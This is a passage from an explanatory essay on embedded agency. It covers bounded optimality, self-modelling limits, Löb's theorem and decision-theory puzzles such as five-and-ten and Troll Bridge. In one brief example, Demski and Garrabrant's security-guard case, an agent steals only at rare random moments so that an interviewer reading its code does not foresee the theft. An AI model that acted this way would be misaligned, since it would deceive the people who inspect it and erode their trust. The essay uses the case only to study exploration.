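If the robot wrongly believes that thinking loses it no points, it has no reason to stop, because another minute always improves the plan a little. After about 50 minutes, it has lost more points than the plan will earn. On an ordinary computer, it might eventually stop after about six hours, when the improvements became too small for the machine's arithmetic to register. By then it would have lost roughly 70 points by thinking about a plan that earns 10.

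Smaller errors do much less damage. Suppose delay and electricity each account for half of the cost, and the robot counts only the delay. It believes that a minute costs 0.1, plans for 23 minutes and nets 4.4. A robot that overestimates the cost at 0.4 a minute plans for 9 minutes and nets 4.2. So an agent only needs to estimate the cost of its thinking to the right order of magnitude. Each time the robot's estimate falls by a factor of ten, it plans for another 23 minutes.

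A fixed penalty per minute of thinking is a simplification. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of keeping a taxi waiting, but note that no real penalty can keep rising like this forever. In other tasks, thinking carries no penalty until a deadline, after which acting is useless. The robot stranded by its own planning had something close to a deadline one hour into its search.

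### The regress

To calculate the value of a computation, an agent has to estimate how much the computation will improve its choice. Making that estimate is also a computation, and it may not be worth doing. To find out, the agent would need another estimate, and so on without end.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the simplest version of the problem, $D_0$, the options are amounts of money. The person can also choose how to work out the amount, so a fuller version, $D_1$, includes methods of deliberation. $D_2$ adds ways of choosing a method, $D_3$ adds ways of choosing among those, and each is added for the same reason as the one before.

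In the stopping problem, suppose that after each minute of planning, the robot takes 15 seconds to estimate whether another minute would be worthwhile. Each minute of planning then takes 0.25 points off its score instead of 0.2. Even if the robot stops at the best time, after about 14 minutes, its net value falls from 4.8 to 4.0. A robot that always plans for exactly 15 minutes and never checks nets 4.77, close to the original 4.8.

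The estimates can also be harder to make than the original problem is to solve. To find the best sequence of positions to examine, a chess program would have to compare an enormous number of sequences, when it only has to choose a move. Russell and Subramanian therefore consider perfect metareasoning seldom useful, although simple approximations have worked well.

Some theorists have tried to solve the whole hierarchy at once. According to Thorstad, Barton Lipman proved that the problems $D_0$, $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on eventually converge to one that contains every option for acting and for deliberating. Philippe Mongin found that a solution could exist only if the agent's method of deliberation gave the same answer in every state of the world, which would mean ignoring the evidence. Thorstad objects that such infinite hierarchies have little to do with the problems limited agents face. Each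 new level takes much more effort than the last and the benefits soon diminish, which also suggests that an agent loses little by ending the regress after a level or two.

### Ways to end it

The simplest way to end the regress is to follow a rule that takes little effort to apply, without asking whether it is the best one. The 15-minute limit is such a rule. Another is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Thorstad's example is a traveller who wants a three-star hotel room with breakfast, for less than \$150 and within five miles of a conference. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all her conditions. This saves effort, but she might reject an excellent \$100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for \$149. Thorstad argues that satisficing can be a rational way to choose even when the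 resulting choice looks irrational.

A rule that works well in one situation may work badly in another. If an urgent order made the robot lose 0.8 points for each minute of planning, the 15-minute rule would leave it 4.2 points worse off overall. It should plan for only about two minutes, and even then it would gain just 0.2 points.

An interruptible algorithm, or anytime algorithm, always has an answer ready and improves it for as long as it runs. One example is a search that stores the best load of parcels found so far. The robot doesn't have to know in advance how much time it has, because it can act on the latest answer whenever something interrupts the search.

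Russell and Subramanian show how to build an interruptible program out of programs that each need a fixed amount of time. The machine runs the best one-second program, then the best two-second program, then the best four-second program, doubling the time at each step. If it is interrupted just before 15 seconds, it has finished the four-second program but not the eight-second one, so it has to use the four-second program's answer. A machine four times as fast would already have finished the 16-second program. Russell and Subramanian prove that a fourfold increase in speed is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline, however late the interruption comes, if each program is the best for its time limit.

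An interruptible program can be stopped safely, but that doesn't determine when it should stop. If a warning comes before the deadline, the program can run until then. If each minute of delay makes the answer less valuable, the designer can have the program stop once its answer reaches a target quality. Without a warning or a target, the agent is, in Russell and Subramanian's words, "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". They compare this to a scientist who keeps improving a paper while a rival may be about to publish the same result.

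An agent can also learn when to stop thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the control of thinking as a decision problem. The state is the agent's current beliefs, and the actions are the available computations, plus one that ends deliberation and carries out the choice that looks best. The agent is penalized for each computation and rewarded for the final choice. With enough practice problems, a learning program can find a good policy for this task, and developers now try to do the same for language models that reason at length before answering.

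Learning the policy may take a lot of computing, but the agent can do it in advance, on mains power, and the policy is quick to use afterwards. However, the policy depends on the practice problems. If planning never drained a battery during training, the robot had no reason to learn to stop planning before the battery runs low.

### Bounded optimality

Each of these methods moves some of the work from the agent to whoever designs or trains it. Russell and Subramanian base a definition of rationality on this shift. They reject perfect rationality, which means taking the best action at every instant, because computing that action takes time. They also reject calculative rationality, which means eventually finding the action that would have been best when the agent started thinking, because a chess program could have this property and still take $10^{50}$ times too long to move.

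They propose bounded optimality instead. An agent has this property if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine. In symbols, the best program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\;\sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E).$$

Here $M$ is the machine, with its particular speed and memory, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run. $E$ ranges over the environments the agent might face, and $p(E)$ is the probability of each. $V(l,M,E)$ measures how well things turn out when program $l$ runs on machine $M$ in environment $E$.

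The environment keeps changing while the program runs. If the program hasn't decided in time, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. In a chess tournament, a program that needs a century to find the perfect move loses on time, so it gets a low score.

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says he wanted a definition of intelligence that some machine could meet. A finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best. But even a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has room for about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs, a number with some 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which of them is best at chess.

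The definition also deals with the regress, because the designer compares whole programs, and each program's score already includes the time it spends thinking, thinking about its thinking, and so on. The best program may contain several levels of metareasoning or none. The designer also has limited time and must decide how long to keep looking for a better program. But the designer does this work only once, and the agent may benefit from it thousands of times. If an engineer spends 100 hours improving a robot's planner and the robot then makes 10,000 trips, that is 36 seconds of work per trip.

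Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for simple tasks, including a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. The designer could choose from 40 readers, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a reader that runs for $t$ seconds is right with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$, and that the next letter arrives at a random time. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to use its best answer so far or reject the current letter.

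The best program runs several readers in order, from quick to slow, so the machine has a quick answer if the next letter comes early and a more accurate one if it comes late. At about six letters a minute, this program did about 7% better than the best single reader on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

To find this program, Russell and Subramanian had to specify a good deal about the machine and the world:

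- how long each reader takes on this machine;
- how accurate each reader is;
- how likely the next letter is to arrive at any given moment;
- how much a correctly sorted, wrongly sorted or rejected letter is worth.

A designer can learn some of this from experience. Suppose each learned reader is within $\epsilon$ of the best reader with the same running time, and the estimate of each reader's quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program then falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. If both errors are 0.01, the loss is at most 0.03. The theorem assumes that the running times and the timing of the letters are known. If letters start to arrive much faster than the designer expected, the program may no longer be the best for its machine.

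For larger tasks, finding the best program is probably out of reach. Russell and Subramanian therefore offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as any other program does on the original machine. Roughly, the program must use the right method, but its details need not be perfect.

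Bounded optimality accounts for the time thinking takes, but not for all its physical effects. In Russell and Subramanian's equations, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, so thinking doesn't drain a battery unless a designer counts the processor's power use as one of those actions. The machine $M$ is also outside the environment, so nothing can damage it.

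### When the environment computes the agent

Orseau and Ring's theory of space-time embedded intelligence removes the separation between agent and environment by having the environment run the agent's program. The agent is a pattern of bits in the environment, and it changes according to the same laws as everything else. There are no separate actions or percepts, since anything the agent does or learns is a change in those bits. Nobody has to set a limit on thinking time, because the environment determines how much computing takes place.

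Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's initial program, and let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the environment at step $t$, including its program and its memory. The value of a history up to step $t-1$ is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

and the best initial program is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1).$$

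The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of agents from step 1 to step $t$;
- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible agents, and $\Pi^{l}$ contains those that are at most $l$ bits long;
- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$ next, given its history;
- $u$ is the utility function, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1;
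- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the weights of all the steps add up to one.

The equation is recursive because $V$ appears on both sides. The value of the present history is the average, over everything the agent might become next, of the utility at that step plus the value of what follows. The length limit applies only to the initial program, which the programmers have to write. After that, the agent can grow as large as the environment allows.

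Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells. The agent is a patch of cells that contains a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart is intact and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

Suppose an agent could run one of two programs. The quick one dodges gliders by a simple rule and has an 80% chance of surviving each step. The careful one spends its first step calculating where the gliders will go. It has only a 50% chance of surviving that step, but avoids every glider afterwards. If two steps count equally, the quick program has a value of $\tfrac12(0.8+0.64)=0.72$, and the careful one has a value of 0.5. If ten steps count equally, the quick program's value falls to 0.36, while the careful one's is still 0.5. The comparison needs no separate penalty for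 calculating, because the survival probabilities already include the risk to the agent while the environment carries out the calculation.

After the first step, the theory's equation treats none of the agent's choices as free, because everything the agent does follows from its program and the laws of its world. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and that these programmers are part of the environment too. The agent doesn't have to contain a description of its utility function. It doesn't have to reason about itself either, because the programmers select the program with the highest value, which will reason about itself only as much as is useful.

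Selecting a program this way requires knowing $\rho$, which describes how the world works, down to what happens inside the agent's processor. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard praises the theory because it can express any way of embedding an agent in its environment, but he objects that it gives no method for calculating $\rho$. AIXI can compare its candidate worlds with its observations, whereas Orseau and Ring's equation includes no observations to learn from. Hibbard concludes that the theory can't be the basis for designing an embedded agent.

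Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. They suggest thinking of it as a simplicity-weighted mixture of possible worlds, like AIXI's, adjusted to include whatever people already know. This answers part of Hibbard's objection by specifying what $\rho$ could be, but it doesn't help anyone calculate $\rho$, because such a mixture is uncomputable.

The lack of assumptions is also why Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theory is useful, although they grant that it seems to include every problem of being embedded. The mail sorter example supports their view, since Russell and Subramanian could find its best program because they had assumed a great deal about the readers and the letters. Orseau and Ring's equation applies to any agent in any world, but a designer would have to add similar assumptions to get a program from it.

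Hibbard's alternative is an agent that learns a model of itself from its own history. A limited agent can't work out what it would do with a faster processor by simulating one, because the world would change before the simulation finished. Instead, it calculates how much utility followed each earlier point in its history, adds these figures to its record as though they were observations, and learns to predict them from its actions. If its results improved after it gained memory in the past, it can expect more memory to help again, without calculating how. The prediction is approximate, and it is least reliable for changes unlike any the agent has experienced.

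## Why an agent cannot hold a complete model of itself

An agent can't, in general, keep an exact and current record of a world that contains it, and it can't always predict what it will do. It can still know some things about itself exactly, because a program can contain its own complete source code. Hibbard's agent learns a rough model of itself from its own history.

### Counting states

If an agent has 3 bits of memory and the only other thing in its world is a lamp, its memory can't have a different state for each state of the world. The memory has $2^3=8$ possible states and the lamp is either on or off, so the world has 16. In general, $n$ bits of memory can distinguish at most $2^n$ states, but a world that contains those $n$ bits and at least one more has at least $2^{n+1}$ states.

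Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." In the lamp example, the memory's state fully describes the memory, but that leaves no capacity to describe the lamp.

Real memories fall much further short, because each bit takes up many atoms. A gram of silicon contains about $2\times10^{22}$ atoms, so a one-gram chip that stores a terabyte, or $8\times10^{12}$ bits, has nearly three billion atoms for every bit.

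The counting argument assumes that all 16 states can occur. If a wire keeps the first bit of the agent's memory equal to the state of the lamp, only eight ever occur, and the memory identifies each of them. An agent can therefore have an exact model of a world that is regular enough.

### Programs that contain themselves

It may seem that an exact self-model would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. For source code, this is false. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

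```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a copy of the template and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. The program avoids endless nesting by using the same text twice, once as the template and once to fill the gap.

A program can print its own source code and also calculate with it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any calculation a program could do on another program's text, there is a program that does it on its own text. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, compares the argument against self-models to an old argument that no machine could copy itself without destroying itself. The mathematician John von Neumann refuted that older argument by designing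 a pattern in a grid of cells that builds a copy of itself and survives.

A large world can also have a short exact description. In the Game of Life, the rule takes a few sentences to state, and one well-known starting pattern has only five black cells. Yet this pattern keeps changing unpredictably for 1,103 steps before it settles down. An agent could store the rule and the five cells and still not know what the grid will look like at step 1,000 until it did the calculation.

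Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. An agent might know the laws and starting state of its universe but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Standard probability theory cannot describe such an agent, because it assumes that anyone who holds a belief also knows everything that follows from it.

### Exact, but late

An agent can sometimes compute an exact model of itself if it can wait for the result. Wolpert considers a universe whose laws a computer can calculate, and which contains a computer whose memory can grow as needed. He proves that for any chosen moment, there is a program that will eventually output the state of the whole universe at that moment, including the state of the computer running it.

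In a rough version of one of his examples, somebody loads a laptop at noon with the complete state of everything outside it, then isolates it. The laptop has to describe the universe at one o'clock. For the first hour it only counts the time, so its own state at one is easy to describe as the noon data plus a counter that reads one hour. It then uses the noon data to calculate the state of the rest of the universe at one. If it finishes at five, its memory holds an exact description of the universe, laptop included, as it was four hours earlier.

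Wolpert concedes that this is mild cheating, because the laptop does no real work for the first hour, but he also describes a version in which it works throughout. He doesn't claim that our universe would allow such a computer.

The delay is unavoidable. Let $n_t$ be the contents of the computer's memory at time $t$, and $w_t$ the state of everything else. If the computer finished describing time $t$ at time $t$ itself, its memory would have to satisfy

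$$n_t=\langle w_t,\,n_t\rangle ,$$

where the brackets stand for a string of bits that encodes both parts. But this string is longer than $n_t$ alone, so the two can't be equal. This is the counting argument again, applied to a particular moment. (The proof assumes a code that writes out both parts in full, which rules out shortcuts like the wire between the lamp and the memory.)

An agent often doesn't need every detail. The delivery robot with 60 parcels can instantly calculate that its search would take 36 years, because the length of the search depends only on the number of loads. But it generally can't find out which load the search would select without doing most of the search.

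### A program that defies its predictor

For some programs, even unlimited patience doesn't help. Suppose that somebody has written a program called `predict`, which reads the source code of any other program and forecasts whether it will go left or right. The following program uses it:

```python
def act():
    forecast = predict(my_source_code)
    if forecast == "left":
        return "right"
    return "left"
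```

Here `my_source_code` stands for the text of the whole program, which the program can reconstruct as a quine does. If the forecast is "left", the program goes right, and if the forecast is "right", it goes left. A predictor that tried to simulate the program would reach the line that calls the predictor, begin simulating that call, and never return an answer. A predictor with a time limit could return a guess, but the guess would be wrong.

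This is a diagonal argument. Georg Cantor introduced the method in 1891, and Alan Turing later used it to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Demski and Garrabrant give a version without computers. A cartographer has to map the final route of a road still under construction, but the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves that any device that gives yes-or-no answers must get at least one question wrong. The question is, in effect, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", and either answer is false. This holds even in a finite, deterministic universe, and even for a device more powerful than any computer. Combining several devices doesn't help, because anyone can ask the same question about their joint answer.

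A different device may still be able to answer correctly. But Wolpert also proves that two devices can't each reliably predict the other if every way of setting up one is compatible with every way of setting up the other. For example, somebody asks Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob will *not* answer "yes". If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

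*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a defiant device in a laboratory. A single photon enters an instrument that sends it to one of two detectors, depending on a setting. A controller runs the predictor on a full description of the experiment, waits for its forecast, and then chooses the setting that sends the photon to the detector that the predictor did not forecast. The photon's path has to be long enough for the controller to finish before the photon reaches the adjustable part. In principle, an ordinary switch and a lamp would also make the forecast wrong, so the failure doesn't depend on quantum physics.

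Randomness doesn't help the predictor either. If it chooses its forecast by tossing a coin, the controller reads the forecast and does the opposite. The predictor could be right half the time only if the controller couldn't see the result.

Wani and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns the worst case. It guarantees that a given predictor gets at least one experiment wrong, but the predictor may be accurate on nearly everything else. Their remedy is to prevent a forecast about the current run from affecting that run's outcome. The controller may still record the forecast, use it to plan later runs, and respond to its sensors. The drawback for an agent is that it can't use predictions of its own behaviour when it decides what to do.

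The argument also doesn't show that an agent is unpredictable to others. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will, points out that Alice can predict Bob with only slightly more computing power than he has, as long as she keeps her forecast from him until he has acted, for example in a sealed envelope. According to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Kurt Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to make it false. He concluded that such a theory exists and that no mischievous person will ever learn it.

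### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Many guarantees about learning agents assume realizability, which means that the true world is in the agent's hypothesis class. The agent must give the true hypothesis a probability above zero, but it doesn't have to know which hypothesis is true.

AIXI fails this condition in any world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. A diagonal argument shows part of why. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method of prediction, which eventually learns to predict any sequence of bits that a program can generate. Suppose a program could carry out this method exactly. A second program could then run it and, at each step, print whichever bit the method gave a lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities were equal. Because a program generated this sequence, the method should learn to predict it.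 But the method would give each printed bit a probability of at most one half, so it would never learn to predict the sequence. This contradiction shows that no program can carry out the method exactly.

AIXItl is computable but far too slow to be one of its own candidates, so making the agent computable doesn't solve the problem by itself. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI in which the agent and its hypotheses have access to the same reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Sharing the oracle restores realizability.

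Without realizability, an agent like AIXI keeps one useful guarantee. Let $w(h)$ be the probability it gives hypothesis $h$ at the start, $h(e)$ the probability that $h$ gives to everything the agent has seen, and $P(e)$ the probability that the agent gave to it. Since $P(e)$ is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses, it is at least $w(h)\,h(e)$, and therefore

$$-\log_2 P(e)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(e)+\log_2\frac{1}{w(h)} .$$

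The left side measures the agent's prediction error in bits. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,024, the agent's total error can't exceed that hypothesis's by more than 10 bits, however long the agent runs. AIXI is therefore guaranteed only to predict nearly as well as any computable predictor, which is why Demski and Garrabrant say that it doesn't exactly assume that the world is computable.

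An agent's beliefs may be badly wrong if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, so the agent will give odds of around $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. Eventually the tosses will favour the other hypothesis just as strongly, and the agent will keep switching between the two forever.

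Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can fail, including estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal relationships. They also note that the guarantee covers only AIXI's predictions. The known results about how well it acts all assume realizability. One of these results is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the world is drawn at random from AIXI's prior, which is nearly the definition of AIXI.

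One objection to AIXI is that it achieves its results by being much bigger than the world it has to learn about, which an embedded agent can never be. The fact that nobody can run AIXI is not enough reason to object to it, because such an ideal may still explain something about agents that people can build.

### An automaton inside a larger world

*The World Is Bigger!* starts from the world instead of the agent. The world has to be able to run any program, as the Game of Life can, and Lewandowski and colleagues treat an agent inside it as an automaton, a simple machine with input cells, output cells and internal cells. If $x$ is its input and $\theta$ its internal state, it produces the output $y$ and the next internal state $\theta'$ by two fixed rules:

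$$y=\pi(x,\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x,\theta).$$

The environment carries out both rules by following its own. In machine-learning terms, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ contains everything the agent has learned, and $u$ is how it learns.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of possible internal states sets an upper limit on the automaton's capacity, so there are always some patterns of behaviour it can't produce. For example, an automaton with three internal cells, each black or white, has eight states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself, so it can't flash a lamp exactly once every nine steps.

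A finite machine outside the world would have the same limit, but being embedded also limits how closely the automaton can follow events. An automaton needs a minimum number of cells, so it can't read arbitrarily small parts of the world, and the environment may take several steps to carry out one step of the automaton.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such agents, which they call interactivity. It measures how much shorter the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour can be when it is given the agent's past. An agent scores low if it always does the same thing, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. The highest possible score is roughly proportional to the agent's capacity.

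Calculating this score exactly would take more resources than the agent has, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. The agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One part of the agent chose actions, and another learned to predict them. The agent planned 10 steps ahead and earned a high score if a predictor that kept learning made much smaller errors over those steps than a copy that had stopped learning.

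Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept up a high score by producing slowly changing waves, while the scores of nonlinear networks, the more usual kind, collapsed. Adding layers, up to four, raised the linear networks' scores considerably, but widening them helped only a little.

The agent had nothing to predict except itself, so these results don't measure how well an embedded agent can model its surroundings. The training method may also have affected the results. Planning 10 steps ahead with a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer network, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the resulting instability could explain part of the nonlinear networks' failure.

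## How predicting its own behaviour disturbs an agent's choices

When an agent can predict what it will do, the prediction may interfere with its choice. To choose between two actions, the agent has to consider what would happen if it took each of them. If it already knows which one it will take, it has to reason about the other as something that won't happen.

### Dividing by zero

One common way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes it. The probability of outcome $B$ given action $A$ is

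$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}.$$

Suppose a delivery robot thinks there is a 20% chance that it will take the ferry, and a 15% chance that it will take the ferry and arrive on time. Its chance of arriving on time if it takes the ferry is then $0.15/0.20$, or 75%. But suppose it first reads its own source code and works out that it will take the bridge. Both probabilities fall to zero, and the same division gives $0/0$, which is undefined, so the robot can no longer compare the ferry with the bridge.

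Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is hard to avoid in standard probability theory. The theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, so an agent that knows its own source code and inputs also knows its next action.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by logical proof doesn't have to divide by anything, but it can make a stranger mistake. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent and its universe are two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

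```python
def agent():
    for x, y in proved_pairs(time_limit):
        if x > y:
            return 5
    return 10

def universe():
    return agent()
```

The agent takes either \$5 or \$10, and the universe pays it that amount. The function `proved_pairs` searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets $x$, and if it takes 10, it gets $y$". If the agent finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. With enough time to search, the agent always finds such a proof, though we would expect it never to.

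The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\Box P$ mean that a formal system can prove the statement $P$. Löb's theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

In words, if the system can prove that $P$ is true whenever $P$ is provable, then it can prove $P$. So it can prove $\Box P\to P$ only for statements that it can prove anyway. An essay in *Inference* explains why this is surprising. If a system's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so one might expect it to prove $\Box P\to P$ for every statement.

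Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence $S$, which states "If $S$ has a proof, then $P$." Suppose $S$ has a proof. Then the system can also prove that $S$ has a proof, by one of three standard conditions on formal proof listed in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook. From $S$ and the fact that $S$ has a proof, the system can prove $P$. We assumed that if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true, so if $S$ has a proof, $P$ is true. This is what $S$ states, so we have proved $S$, and $P$ follows.

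In the five-and-ten problem, let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent can find a proof of $P$.
2. Since 5 is larger than 0, the agent takes the \$5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the \$10, so the second half is true as well, because in formal logic "if $X$, then $Y$" is true whenever $X$ is false.
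5. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. The agent can prove this by reading the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the \$5.

Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but the agent eventually stops searching for one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited time and memory.

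The agent has made no logical error, but it has proved a true statement and used it as though it were a counterfactual. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. More experience won't correct it, because the agent never takes the \$10 and so never sees what it would have got.

The example relies on the agent taking the \$10 by default. If the agent instead searched for proofs from shortest to longest and acted on the first it found, it would still take the \$10 here, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But in a universe whose program is long and hard to follow, that proof becomes long too. Spurious proofs stay short, because they don't require working out what would happen if the agent took the other bill.

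A problem remains even if an agent can never be certain of its actions because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then probably make other bad choices too. Because the probability of going right is above zero, the agent can calculate what to expect if it goes right, and it expects a disaster. If that is its only reason for going left, it may be avoiding a perfectly good path.

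### Acting at random

The agent could instead try each action occasionally. Suppose it plays the five-and-ten game 1,000 times, and in one round out of 100 it tosses a coin to choose a bill. It will take the \$10 by chance about five times and get \$10 each time. Random actions could also help an agent discover that its outputs have effects, as in Christiano's example of the computer in a box.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that the current round was ordinary, it could treat exploratory rounds as a different situation and ignore what it had learned from them. One way to prevent this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

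Exploration shows what happens when an agent does something unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it does the same thing consistently. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and won't hire a thief. Say the job pays 50 points and the agent could steal goods worth another 100. If it steals only on rare random occasions, the interviewer may hire it without foreseeing the theft. The agent's records then show that honest rounds earn 50 points and dishonest ones earn 150. If it concludes that it should always steal, the interviewer will see this in its code and won't hire it, so it will earn nothing.

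### The chicken rule

Another repair makes it impossible for an agent to prove what it won't do. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. Vladimir Slepnev described the method in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and credited the basic idea to himself and Vladimir Nesov.

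If the agent's logic is sound, the rule never applies, because a proof that the agent won't take the \$10 would make the agent take it, and the proof's conclusion would be false. The rule also blocks the argument that led to the \$5. At step 2, the agent could use its proof of $P$ to prove that it won't take the \$10, and the rule would then make it take the \$10.

Slepnev's agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that tells it whether a statement has a proof, however long. This prevents the agent from searching forever for a proof (Benson-Tilsen, 2014). The agent then proves what each action would earn and takes the one that earns the most. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the \$10.

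*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the chicken rule causes the mistake. An agent would gain 10 points by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge, costing the agent 10 points, if it crosses for a stupid reason. The agent uses probabilities, is certain of anything it can prove, and follows three rules:

- if it is certain that it won't cross, it crosses;
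- if it is certain that it will cross, it stays;
- otherwise it does whatever has the higher expected value, and stays if there is a tie.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule at the top of the list. An agent with sound logic never crosses for that reason, so it could cross safely. But let $Q$ be the statement "if I cross, I lose 10 points", and suppose the agent has a proof of $Q$. It then expects to lose 10 points by crossing, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof of $Q$ would therefore make $Q$ true, so by Löb's theorem $Q$ has a proof, and the agent never crosses.

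The agent refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would blow up, not because it is cautious. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as stupid, because the same argument still applies. An agent that learns from experience may then cross safely many times before it finds the proof and stops crossing. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which doesn't reason about proofs, can avoid the problem if it starts out optimistic about crossing.

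One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because it could cross only if it had proved that its own logic was consistent, and a system like this can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The post's author replied that a chess player has to work out what a move would lead to before deciding that it is mad. Otherwise she might avoid a good move because it looks mad, when her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

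The author doesn't claim that such cases are common, and acknowledges that Troll Bridge may be too hard. But removing the chicken rule brings back spurious proofs, which arise in much more ordinary situations.

### Twins

An agent's output may also occur in more than one place. Suppose two robots in separate rooms run the same program and receive the same inputs. Each can press "give", which sends 3 points to the other robot, or "keep", which earns 1 point for itself. Each robot gets 3 points if both give and 1 point if both keep. If only one gave, it would get nothing and the other would get 4. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

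Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Pressing a button in one room has no effect on the other, so the robot treats its twin's choice as fixed. If the twin gives with probability $q$, giving is worth $3q$ and keeping is worth $3q+1$. Keeping is better by 1 point whatever $q$ is, so both robots keep and get 1 point each.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. If the robot gives, its twin almost certainly gives too. Let $r$ be the probability that the twins do the same thing. Giving is then worth $3r$ and keeping is worth $1+3(1-r)$, so giving is better whenever $r$ is above two thirds. For exact copies, $r=1$, so giving earns 3 points and keeping earns 1. This calculation also uses conditional probabilities, so if the robot is already certain that it will keep, calculating the value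 of giving results in $0/0$.

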